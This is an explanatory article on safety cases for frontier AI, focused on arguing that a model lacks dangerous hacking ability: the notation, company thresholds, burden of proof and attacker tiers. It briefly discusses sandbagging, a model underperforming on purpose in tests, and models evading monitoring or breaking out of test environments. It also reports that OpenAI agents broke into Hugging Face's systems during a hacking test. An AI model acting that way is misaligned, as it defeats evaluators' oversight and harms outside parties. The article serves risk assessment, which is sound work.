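# The cyber inability argument: showing that an AI model lacks dangerous hacking ability

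## What a safety case is and what an inability argument claims

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for reactors, oil platforms and railways for decades. Around 2024, governments and AI companies began to sketch them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The cyber inability argument is one of those sketches. Its claim is that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards.

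In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the argument as a template that a developer can fill in for a particular model. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### From reactors to AI models

Under an older, rule-based style of safety regulation, the regulator prescribes a design or a test and the operator complies. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator bears the burden of arguing that the plant meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the default as unsafe, meaning that the system fails unless somebody makes a convincing argument that it should pass.

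In Britain, the nuclear industry was the first to have safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the requirement to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, after which Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 and tied operating licences to a safety case. In offshore oil, the requirement followed the explosion of the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, and according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The railways got their own safety case regulations in 1994, during privatisation and a few years after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash. In aviation, air traffic services and British military aircraft have safety cases,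 but the certification of airliners does not require them, and airliners have an extremely low accident rate.

Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted the method because it seemed sensible to write the reasoning down. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, but their opinion is limited evidence.

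In a well-known safety case failure, an RAF Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. His earlier review of the accident had criticised how safety cases were built and assessed, and critics have since complained that they can become a box-ticking exercise. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call confirmation bias a natural hazard of the method, since a team assigned to build a case for a system will tend to read the evidence in the system's favour. An AI company with a model ready to sell is in much the same position, and Goemans and colleagues list commercial pressure among the ways their own argument could fail.

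The idea reached AI in 2024 partly because companies were already writing safety frameworks, company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and set the protections required at each level of capability. Sixteen companies promised that year to publish one. A framework covers every model a company makes, and it can leave unstated its central assumption that a model below the capability thresholds is safe enough to release. A safety case covers one system and has to defend that assumption. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both mentioned safety cases, or something close to them, in their plans for more capable models.

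AISI announced its own research programme on safety cases on 23 August 2024. It took its definition of a safety case from Britain's Ministry of Defence, which asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". AISI favoured safety cases because they are flexible. AI changes fast and developers take different approaches to safety, so each could argue from the facts of its own system. Buhl and colleagues add that safety cases suit regulators because nobody yet knows which precise rules would reduce the risk, and developers know far more about their models than any official does.

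The approach used in older industries fits AI poorly in one respect, because a model's abilities come out of training and its developer discovers them afterwards. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast AI with systems that engineers design to a precise specification, where the safety argument is largely settled once the design has passed its checks. A model's abilities can also change when someone trains it further or gives it new tools. An AI safety case therefore relies heavily on tests of behaviour. In February 2025 Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI were still not possible.

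### The notation, through one small example

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system, network or program that lets an outsider gain access, alter data or disrupt operations. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker uses it.

Testers use stand-ins rather than let a model attack a real target such as a working power station. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver has to break into a practice system and find a "flag", which is a hidden string of characters. A program can grade the task by checking whether the string is correct. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can try an attack that takes many steps.

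Goemans and colleagues lay out their argument in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a notation from the safety firm Adelard and one of several that date from the 1990s. In CAE, a claim is a statement that someone can assess as true or false. Evidence is a reference to something concrete, such as a test report. An argument explains why the items below a claim support it. The diagram looks like a tree, with one broad claim at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches.

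Suppose a developer wants to establish this claim, a cut-down version of one in the template:

C: The model does not make a technical non-expert as capable as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical national infrastructure.

The non-expert might be a data analyst, the apprentice has one to three years of professional security experience, and the infrastructure means things like power, water and hospitals. C is too broad to check directly. So the developer breaks it into parts, a step called decomposition:

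C1: The model does not give the non-expert that much help in finding vulnerabilities.

C2: The model does not give the non-expert that much help in exploiting them.

C does not yet follow, because an attack might take some third skill, such as staying hidden once inside. The developer also has to assume that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities are the only skills that matter here. This assumption is the side-claim, W: if C1 and C2 are both true, then C is true, or (C1 ∧ C2) → C in symbols. C follows from C1, C2 and W by elementary logic. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend building every deductive step this way, by joining the sub-claims with "and" and then applying the "if". These two rules are so simple that the logic is hard to get wrong, which leaves any doubt about the step in W, where a reviewer can see it.

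C1 is still a statement about the real world, and the developer has no way to observe it. The next move is substitution, which swaps it for a claim about a test:

T1: On a set of vulnerability-finding tasks, the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.

A baseline is the score that people of known skill get on the same tasks without the model's help. Substitution also has a side-claim, which is that the tasks and test conditions resemble real attacks closely enough that a model failing the tasks would also fail at the attacks. Under T1, the developer attaches the record of scores as evidence. The developer supports C2 in the same way, with a set of exploitation tasks.

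A defeater is a specific reason why part of the argument may fail. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. If police caught an amateur who had used the model to break into a water company, that would rebut claim C. If the testers had given the model broken tools, that would undermine the evidence for T1. If the developer had picked tasks it already knew the model would fail, a reader could learn little about real infrastructure from the scores, even if they were accurate. That would undercut the inference from T1 to C1.

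Setting out the argument this way helps people find where they disagree, though it doesn't make a weak argument strong. Two experts who differ over whether a model is safe may find that they agree on the scores and differ only over whether the tasks resemble real attacks. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* mentions that writing the template revealed several such disagreements.

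### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available arguments into four types and explains them using the example of why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, just as an infant could not carry off the diamond.
- Control: the model might cause the harm if left free, but the measures around it prevent that, as a jail holds the robber.
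- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm and reliably does not, like a person who simply does not steal.
- Deference: an AI adviser with a record of sound judgement vouches for the model, much as the head of a security firm might vouch for the vault.

Goemans and colleagues chose inability because they thought it the simplest of these and the best understood. An inability argument depends only on what the model can do at its best. A control argument also depends on how well the monitoring works and how clever people are at getting round it. A trustworthiness argument requires predicting how the model will behave in untested situations. Developers were also already making inability arguments, without calling them that, whenever they published low scores on dangerous tasks as a reason to release a model. Goemans and colleagues chose hacking because the near-term risk was fairly well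 established and researchers had already described the main attack scenarios.

Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous capability as practical, and as strong enough to support a safety case on their own when the model is far from dangerous. They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they rated the same tests weak on scalability, meaning how well an argument extends to more powerful systems. A model that could do half of the economically valuable mental work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

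Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that early safety cases would probably rest on inability and later ones would not, because models that keep improving will eventually cross the thresholds. After that, a developer has to argue that nobody will manage to turn the dangerous ability into serious harm. Developers would first depend on arguments from control, trustworthiness and deference when the stakes were higher than before, yet none of these had well-established methods.

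AISI added that the argument weakens as a model's scores approach the threshold, before it fails outright. Small errors in the tests or the threshold don't affect the conclusion when a model scores far below the threshold, but they can change it when the score is close. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues still treated inability as possibly adequate for the models of the time.

### The template from top to bottom

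A complete safety case would start from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Cyber risk would be one branch of that case, beside others such as biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. The template by Goemans and colleagues covers only the cyber branch, starting from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

They split cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already see and understand, and novel attacks, which AI might one day make possible. The side-claim that these two cover everything is true by definition. The novel half fits poorly in an inability argument because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. It rests instead on the developer's promises to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model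 offline quickly if necessary. Barrett and colleagues worked through a made-up fragment of this branch, in which a developer commits to detecting a novel attack and withdrawing the model within seven days. Even if the monitoring, revision and shutdown procedures are sound, the developer can meet that deadline only if no time passes between one activity and the next, an assumption that is easy to miss when the argument is written in ordinary prose.

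The rest of the template concerns conventional attacks. The developer first lists risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the risk models that require the least skill, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. For each risk model, the developer then picks proxy tasks to stand in for the real ability. In the worked example these are two suites of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, with pass marks that match the skill of different attackers.

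The next step is to choose the test setups. The model may attempt the tasks alone or with hints from a human supervisor, or volunteers may attempt them with the model's help in a controlled experiment. Results can differ between setups. For example, an attacker with some technical skill could build the model into an agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, and the agent might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model. For each relevant setup, the developer claims that the result fell below the threshold, and provides the scores and some independent check on them.

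Elicitation, at the bottom of the tree, is the effort to draw out a model's best performance with good prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A low score supports the argument only if this effort succeeded. It can fail because the testers didn't try hard enough, which Goemans and colleagues call prosaic underelicitation, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

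The branch for conventional attacks is a single chain of inference from test scores up to acceptable risk, and a false side-claim at any step can break it. Two of those side-claims have no evidence supporting them. One is that the choice of tasks and pass marks covers everything relevant about the proxy. The other is that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important ways for a test to understate what a model can do. Neither is true by definition, and Goemans and colleagues openly mark both as assumptions.

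The template also omits arguments about the developer's organisation. AISI says a full safety case would include these, for instance that the developer has a sound safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right knowledge and training. The omission matters because a developer's own staff may choose the tasks, run the tests and write up the results. The template also does not say how much risk is acceptable. It counts a model as dangerous only if it lifts an attacker to a higher tier of skill, so a model that let one apprentice run a thousand apprentice-level attacks at once would not count as dangerous. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks, and attacks that an AI system carries out by itself, as topics for further work.

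The inability argument claims that a model's hacking ability is below certain thresholds. By December 2026 the strongest models had passed those thresholds, and OpenAI had rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cyber capability. Developers can still make the argument for weaker models, and if AISI was right, the safeguard arguments that replace it will continue to include narrower claims of inability.

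## Setting the claim: the threshold, the deployment and the reader

Almost any useful language model can cause cyber harm. Someone can ask it to explain a published exploit or fix the grammar in a phishing email, and harm may follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document on how the company meets its legal duties, divides cyber risk into three tiers. Even a model in the lowest tier may give material technical help to live attacks that use known methods.

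Nobody could prove that even a weak AI model lacks dangerous hacking ability, because the claim covers every attacker, every target and every way of using the model, and testers can only try some of them. So a developer has to argue for a narrower claim, and each way of narrowing it leaves out some harms.

### Three narrower claims

An uplift claim is that the model does not help a particular kind of attacker too much. The template's main example, about the non-expert and the apprentice, is an uplift claim, and Goemans and colleagues count only a rise to a higher tier of skill as uplift. That claim would still hold if the model made a non-expert twice as good but still worse than an apprentice. It would also hold however much the model helped people who are already experts.

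The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compared its members' safety frameworks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It found that they concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally have no threshold for skilled, well-resourced groups, who may gain less from a model but could do the most damage. The Forum also leaves open how to count a small improvement across a large number of novices. A claim about uplift, meaning how much a model helps human attackers, does not cover a model that attacks by itself.

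An ability claim says that a model cannot perform a particular feat. For example, one of Meta's thresholds is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Testing an ability claim is cheaper than running an uplift experiment because it needs no volunteers. But the claim can be true even if a moderately skilled criminal could use the model to break in. This would happen if the model could do nine of the ten steps in such an attack and needed a person for the tenth.

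A comparative claim is that the model adds no significant risk to what attackers can already get elsewhere. Amazon's threshold is comparative, since it concerns material uplift, beyond other publicly available research or tools, for someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. A comparative claim is often the easiest to support, because a developer can run the same tests on its own model and on a rival's. But it is barely an inability claim, since both models might be dangerous. Risk can also build up over successive releases. If each release is allowed to be 5% more useful to attackers than the best model already available, ten releases in a row can pass and leave the newest model about 63% more useful than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

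A fixed baseline does not rise as more capable models are released, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only harms that people could not cause if they had existing tools, such as those of 2021, but no frontier AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

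Both OpenAI and Google do consider rivals' models later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it judges that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Google may likewise reason that its release adds little risk if similar models are already public with few protections. There is a fair case for this, since withholding what attackers already have protects hardly anyone. But the argument then depends on the abilities and safeguards of another developer's model, which the company doesn't control and may not know well.

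### What each company's threshold makes a developer disprove

OpenAI was still using its April 2025 definitions in September 2026. Google's framework dates from April 2026, and Anthropic's policy from July 2026. In the table, a "hardened" target is one whose owners have set it up to resist attack.

| Threshold | What puts a model over it | What a developer must disprove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities of practical use | Both kinds of automation, and any other way of removing a bottleneck |
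| OpenAI, Critical | Without human intervention, the model finds zero-days of every severity and builds working exploits for them, across many hardened critical systems; or, from a high-level goal alone, it plans and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets | Both abilities |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A forecast of added harm |
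| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | Nothing specific to cyber |

A model is Critical if it meets either the zero-day condition or the condition about novel attacks. OpenAI confirmed that either is enough in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it announced that its Astra model had reached that level. The inability claim is therefore that a model meets neither condition. A developer that showed only that its model writes poor exploits would not rule out the second.

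The qualifiers in Z favour the developer. OpenAI's wording requires many systems and all levels of severity, so a model that found and exploited one zero-day in one browser would not obviously meet the condition. OpenAI gives no number for "many". Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation.

The High threshold covers more than the two kinds of automation it names, which are only examples. A developer that showed its model could do neither would still have to consider other bottlenecks. The threshold also covers sheer volume, which the template leaves out.

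Google's threshold is about consequences. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, but a test of the model bears directly on only the success rate. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds", which can draw on test scores and expert opinion, to warn it that a model may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the real threshold. If Google judges that the model is still distant and the risk is acceptable, it may reset the alert. That is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but a company under commercial pressure might do the same, so outsiders would want to see the reasons. In April 2026 Google also added a set of lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, including one for chemical, biological, radiological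 and nuclear weapons but none for cyber.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (AI pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and for automated research. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) puts cyber offence under a separate document with its own tiers, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy California law. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), cyber therefore had no chapter or rating in that report, but it led to more of the report's changes than any other subject. Earlier that year, Anthropic had kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, although the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this.

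"Below the threshold" therefore means something different at each company. A model could be below Critical because it needs a person to steer it, yet still help enough people to cross Google's threshold.

### Who has to prove what

Two companies with identical thresholds could still treat the same model differently, depending on what they do when they are unsure. One might add safeguards only when the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, while the other might add them unless the evidence rules that out.

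Suppose the evaluators think there is a 40% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose also that a crossing counts as shown when its probability is above 95% and as ruled out when it is below 5%. A company that waits for proof of danger would release the model as it is, while a company that demands proof of inability would not. The inability argument matters only at the second company, because the first could run a few easy tests, find nothing and release the model.

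OpenAI now requires proof of inability, at least some of the time. Under its 2025 policy, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below High if its scores on automated tests stay under levels set in advance. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In the governance framework, OpenAI also reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were.

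On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet them. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September. If it had waited for proof of danger, those controls could have come 25 days later.

The drawback of demanding proof of inability is that the proof becomes harder to give as tests become too easy. OpenAI's scores on one capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. When a model does well on most of the available tests, the developer may have no way left to rule out a threshold, even if the model has not crossed it. Anthropic (2026) described this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model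 was below the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It responded by deciding to write sabotage risk reports for all later models clearly more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5, without waiting to settle the threshold question.

How heavy a burden of proof a company should set depends mostly on which mistake is worse. A false alarm delays a useful product and hinders defenders, who use the same skills as attackers to find and fix flaws. A false reassurance leads to the public release of a dangerous model. That mistake is permanent if anyone can download the model's files, which is a good reason to demand proof of inability for such models even if a company is more relaxed about others.

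A low test score supports a stronger conclusion than a high one. If an attack requires a particular skill, a model without that skill cannot carry it out, but a model with the skill may still fail for some other reason. OpenAI makes the same point about some of its own tests, which can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better prompts and tools, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. Developers usually allow for the difference with a safety margin. Under its 2025 rules, Anthropic could deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Developers again have to judge how far is enough, before they know how much more attackers will get out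 of the model than the tests did.

### Words or numbers

The template's threshold is qualitative, "no unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues admit that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They chose it because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and they thought tying test scores to one would suggest rigour that does not exist. How much risk is acceptable also depends on the model's benefits. They treat the acceptable level as a value judgement for somebody else to make before the safety case begins.

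A made-up calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose attackers make n attempts a year on some kind of target. Their success rate is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and each success costs L. The added yearly harm is then

ΔH = n(p₁ − p₀)L

If criminals make 1,000 attempts and each success causes a loss of $10 million, raising their success rate from 1% to 2% gives a ΔH of $100 million. Raising it only to 1.2% gives a ΔH of $20 million. With a limit of $50 million, the decision depends on a difference of less than one percentage point in the success rate of real criminals, which nobody can measure before release. The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, though a helpful model would probably lead more people to try.

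One argument for numerical thresholds is that verbal ones are vague. Company thresholds use many qualifiers, such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these leave developers to use their own judgement and make standards hard to compare. A number chosen in advance is also harder to reinterpret after the results are known.

The number in a threshold can describe test performance instead of harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a threshold for autonomous attacks. A model crosses it if, after proper elicitation, it can solve with 50% reliability offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two evaluators who ran the same test should get about the same answer. xAI and Magic already take a similar approach. According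 to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their policies put heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others.

A number of this kind makes the test repeatable, but somebody still has to explain why the line is at eight hours rather than four, and why solving exercises at that level means a model can do serious damage. So it makes sense to follow the template, which states the top-level threshold in words and sets numerical pass marks for the tests. The judgement then has to be made in the argument connecting the two, where a reviewer can object to it.

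### How the claim changes with access

Goemans and colleagues tell developers to specify how they will deploy the model, because the same scores can support a claim for one kind of release but not for another.

In a limited release, only selected users get the model. Anthropic, for instance, gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but the argument no longer rests on inability alone. It also rests on the claim that vetted users will not misuse the model, which OpenAI classes as a safeguard. A developer that needs vetting to make the risk acceptable is no longer arguing that the model is too weak to matter.

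Anyone can write prompts or build an agent around a model offered through a public interface, while the model itself stays on the developer's computers. The inability claim has to hold against everything users can do through that interface. The developer can watch for misuse, revise the safety case and cut off access, so the claim only has to hold until the next revision. New features can change what the claim has to cover. If OpenAI starts to let users fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), its policy calls for a new assessment wherever the old one no longer applies.

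With open weights, the developer publishes the files that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy it, retrain it and strip out its refusals, and the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI's policy is to include fine-tuning in the tests if it plans to release the weights. Goemans and colleagues write that developers need to anticipate more of the possible attacks when they make the case for such a model, because monitoring may not catch harm from other people's copies in time. The claim has to cover every modified version for as long as people use the files, and attackers' tools will improve in the meantime. A safety margin that is comfortable for a public interface may therefore be too small for open release.

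When a developer uses a model internally, the threat may be the model itself. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working through a hacking test. An uplift claim would not have covered this, because there was no human attacker. For internal use, a developer has to argue about what the model can do alone, such as breaking out of its test environment or getting around the company's monitoring. OpenAI requires protections against misaligned models before large-scale internal use at its High threshold, and safeguards throughout development at its Critical threshold. Google requires its assessment of the remaining misuse risk only before external release, and considers background checks and access limits sufficient against rogue employees.

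### Who can ask for the argument, and to what standard

The first readers of an inability argument work for the developer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Google, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable. Google requires a document called a safety case only once a model has reached a critical level. Below that level, Google deems the model acceptable because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. This is a brief inability argument, and Google's rules do not require anyone to develop it into a safety case.

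In its policy, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each of the policy's thresholds. None of these thresholds is for cyber, so the recommendation doesn't cover hacking. For misaligned AI, Anthropic expects the first arguments to be fairly simple and to rely on the limits of what models can do. It also concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

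Outside the companies, the European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. In explaining how it complies, OpenAI writes that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. These are effectively a top claim and its defeaters, so the Code requires something like a safety case without the tree of claims.

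The Code requires developers' elicitation to match what likely attackers could achieve. Under METR's sample framework, which draws mainly on the Code, a developer also adds safety margins and, with a few exceptions, repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. The developer gives independent evaluators the most capable versions of a model, including ones with minimal safeguards. It can skip the independent evaluators if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", so a comparative claim can replace a direct one.

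California's law, SB 53, requires less. Since 1 January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, their other main duties are to publish summaries of their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and confidentially give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They face fines if they break the commitments in their own frameworks. SB 53 does not require a safety case, and developers largely set their own standard.

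The law can change how much harm a developer has to show its model cannot cause. OpenAI's document for California and the EU defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In its voluntary policy, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Showing that a model cannot cause the larger harm does not show that it cannot cause the smaller one.

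New York's RAISE Act also calls for a written safety framework rather than a safety case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) lists the act, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act among the laws that build on companies' own frameworks.

Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law in 2025. It would require the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing serious risks and, for each model they deploy, a system card summarising tests and safeguards. The proposal does not call for a safety case. Its list of serious risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and misaligned AI, but not hacking.

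## Choosing the attack scenarios

Once a developer has settled its claim, it needs a list of risk models to check the claim against. Each risk model combines an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. Goemans and colleagues mention ways of doing harm such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, writing malware, and spear phishing, which means using personal details to trick a particular person into revealing something. The targets they mention range from hardened critical infrastructure to soft targets, meaning anything that is not critical infrastructure.

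The template has seven kinds of attacker. Combined with three ways of doing harm and three grades of target, these make at least 63 risk models. A developer won't test them all, so it has to pick some and justify the choice, for example by citing outside research or asking outsiders to review the list.

### Seven kinds of attacker

Goemans and colleagues rank their attackers from least to most capable. The budgets and times are for a single operation.

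| Attacker | Skill | Budget and time | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security skill; for instance a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000, several weeks | OC1 |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, little or no security knowledge; for instance a data analyst | Up to $1,000, several weeks | None given |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years of professional security experience | Up to $1,000, several weeks | None given |
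| Cybersecurity practitioner | Three to ten years of experience and a technical speciality | Up to $1,000, no time given | None given |
| Cybersecurity expert | Not defined | Not defined | None given |
| Moderately resourced nation state | Specialists in every part of the field; includes commercial hacking firms | Up to $1–10 million, several months | OC4 |
| Well-resourced nation state | The same, with custom-built systems and state infrastructure | Up to $10 million–$1 billion, years | OC5 |

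The last column refers to a scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation's report on protecting AI models from theft. The scale sorts hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). An OC1 operation has one person with limited professional expertise, several days and $1,000. An OC2 operation has one broadly capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 and some hacking infrastructure already in place. An OC3 operation has ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million. An OC4 operation has about 100 people, a year and $10 million, and an OC5 operation has about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

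The two scales match only loosely. An apprentice with $1,000 probably belongs near the top of OC1 or the bottom of OC2, so someone could rise from novice to apprentice without clearly leaving RAND's lowest level. The bigger problem is that no tier in the template corresponds to OC3, where RAND puts the well-known criminal hacking groups. The template's budgets jump from $1,000 for a practitioner to millions for a state, with only the undefined expert tier in between. Unless a developer using the template defines the expert tier, ransomware gangs would have no clear place in the safety case.

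The definition of uplift also excludes any help, however great, that a model gives a well-resourced nation state, because uplift means a rise to a higher tier and such a state is already in the top one.

### The data analyst and the water company

In the template's worked example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice. The non-expert could be a data analyst who can program, has $1,000 and several weeks, and wants to get into a water company's systems.

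The apprentice has the same money and several weeks. The only difference between the two is a few years of experience, which a language model might replace. For the baseline, Goemans and colleagues suggest measuring what both people can do with only an internet search.

Suppose the analyst runs a free scanning tool on the company's website and cannot tell which results matter. The model explains them and points out an outdated program with a published flaw. If it can do this reliably, the analyst may now find vulnerabilities as well as the apprentice does. The developer's argument then fails, even if the analyst still does not know how to exploit them, because the argument requires the model to fall short at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This test is cautious, since a real attacker would need both skills.

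The analyst might do better by fooling an employee. RAND asked experts to rate how feasible various methods are on a scale from 1 to 5. For OC1 attackers, the ratings were 3 for social engineering (manipulating people), using exposed passwords and exploiting flaws that already have a fix, but 1 for finding and exploiting a zero-day. These ratings apply only roughly to a water company, because they were for stealing an AI model from an average technology company. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from experts asked about the theft of AI research secrets. Some methods were feasible even for the weakest attackers, mainly because of defenders' mistakes. A developer with this analyst on its list should therefore include a scenario in which the analyst uses phishing.

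Some researchers would leave the example out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, dropped attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. They wanted to estimate how much AI multiplies existing risks, which can't be done for a type of attack that nobody carries out today. But the absence of past attacks is a poor reason to leave a scenario out of an inability argument. The argument is supposed to rule out, among other things, that the model would let amateurs attack water companies for the first time.

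### When checking the easiest scenarios is enough

Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the easiest risk models, but it is not obvious which those are. The analyst is near the bottom of the list of attackers, but critical infrastructure is the hardest kind of target. A novice attacking a small shop would be easier in both respects. The rule makes more sense if "easiest" means the easiest attack that would still do unacceptable harm. The developer then has to say how much harm is unacceptable.

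A developer who shows that a model cannot enable an easy scenario, and infers that it cannot enable a harder one, is also assuming that any model able to enable the harder scenario could enable the easy one. This assumption is roughly true of human hackers, and it is true by definition of RAND's levels, since each includes the capacities of the levels below. It is not guaranteed to hold for a language model.

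Results from Google DeepMind partly support the assumption. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private hacking tasks. The model solved both of the simplest tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate fell as expert-rated difficulty rose, but it solved a hard task while failing half of the easy ones.

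Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores also varied by skill, from 40% on tasks about avoiding detection to only 6.25% on those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that avoiding detection depended less on typing long sequences of commands without error, which the model often failed to do. The model is far behind those of late 2026, and each percentage comes from a handful of tasks. Still, the result gives a plausible reason why different things might be difficult for people and for models. Murray and colleagues had a related problem when they ranked benchmark tasks by difficulty. The order may differ between models, so a model's score does not always show which tasks it can do.

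Unevenness matters most when attackers already have different skills. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the attacker must succeed at all of them. A novice has a 10% chance at each step, so the whole attack succeeds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. An expert has a 10% chance at one step, finding a new flaw, and a 90% chance at each of the other two, so the attack succeeds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1% of the time.

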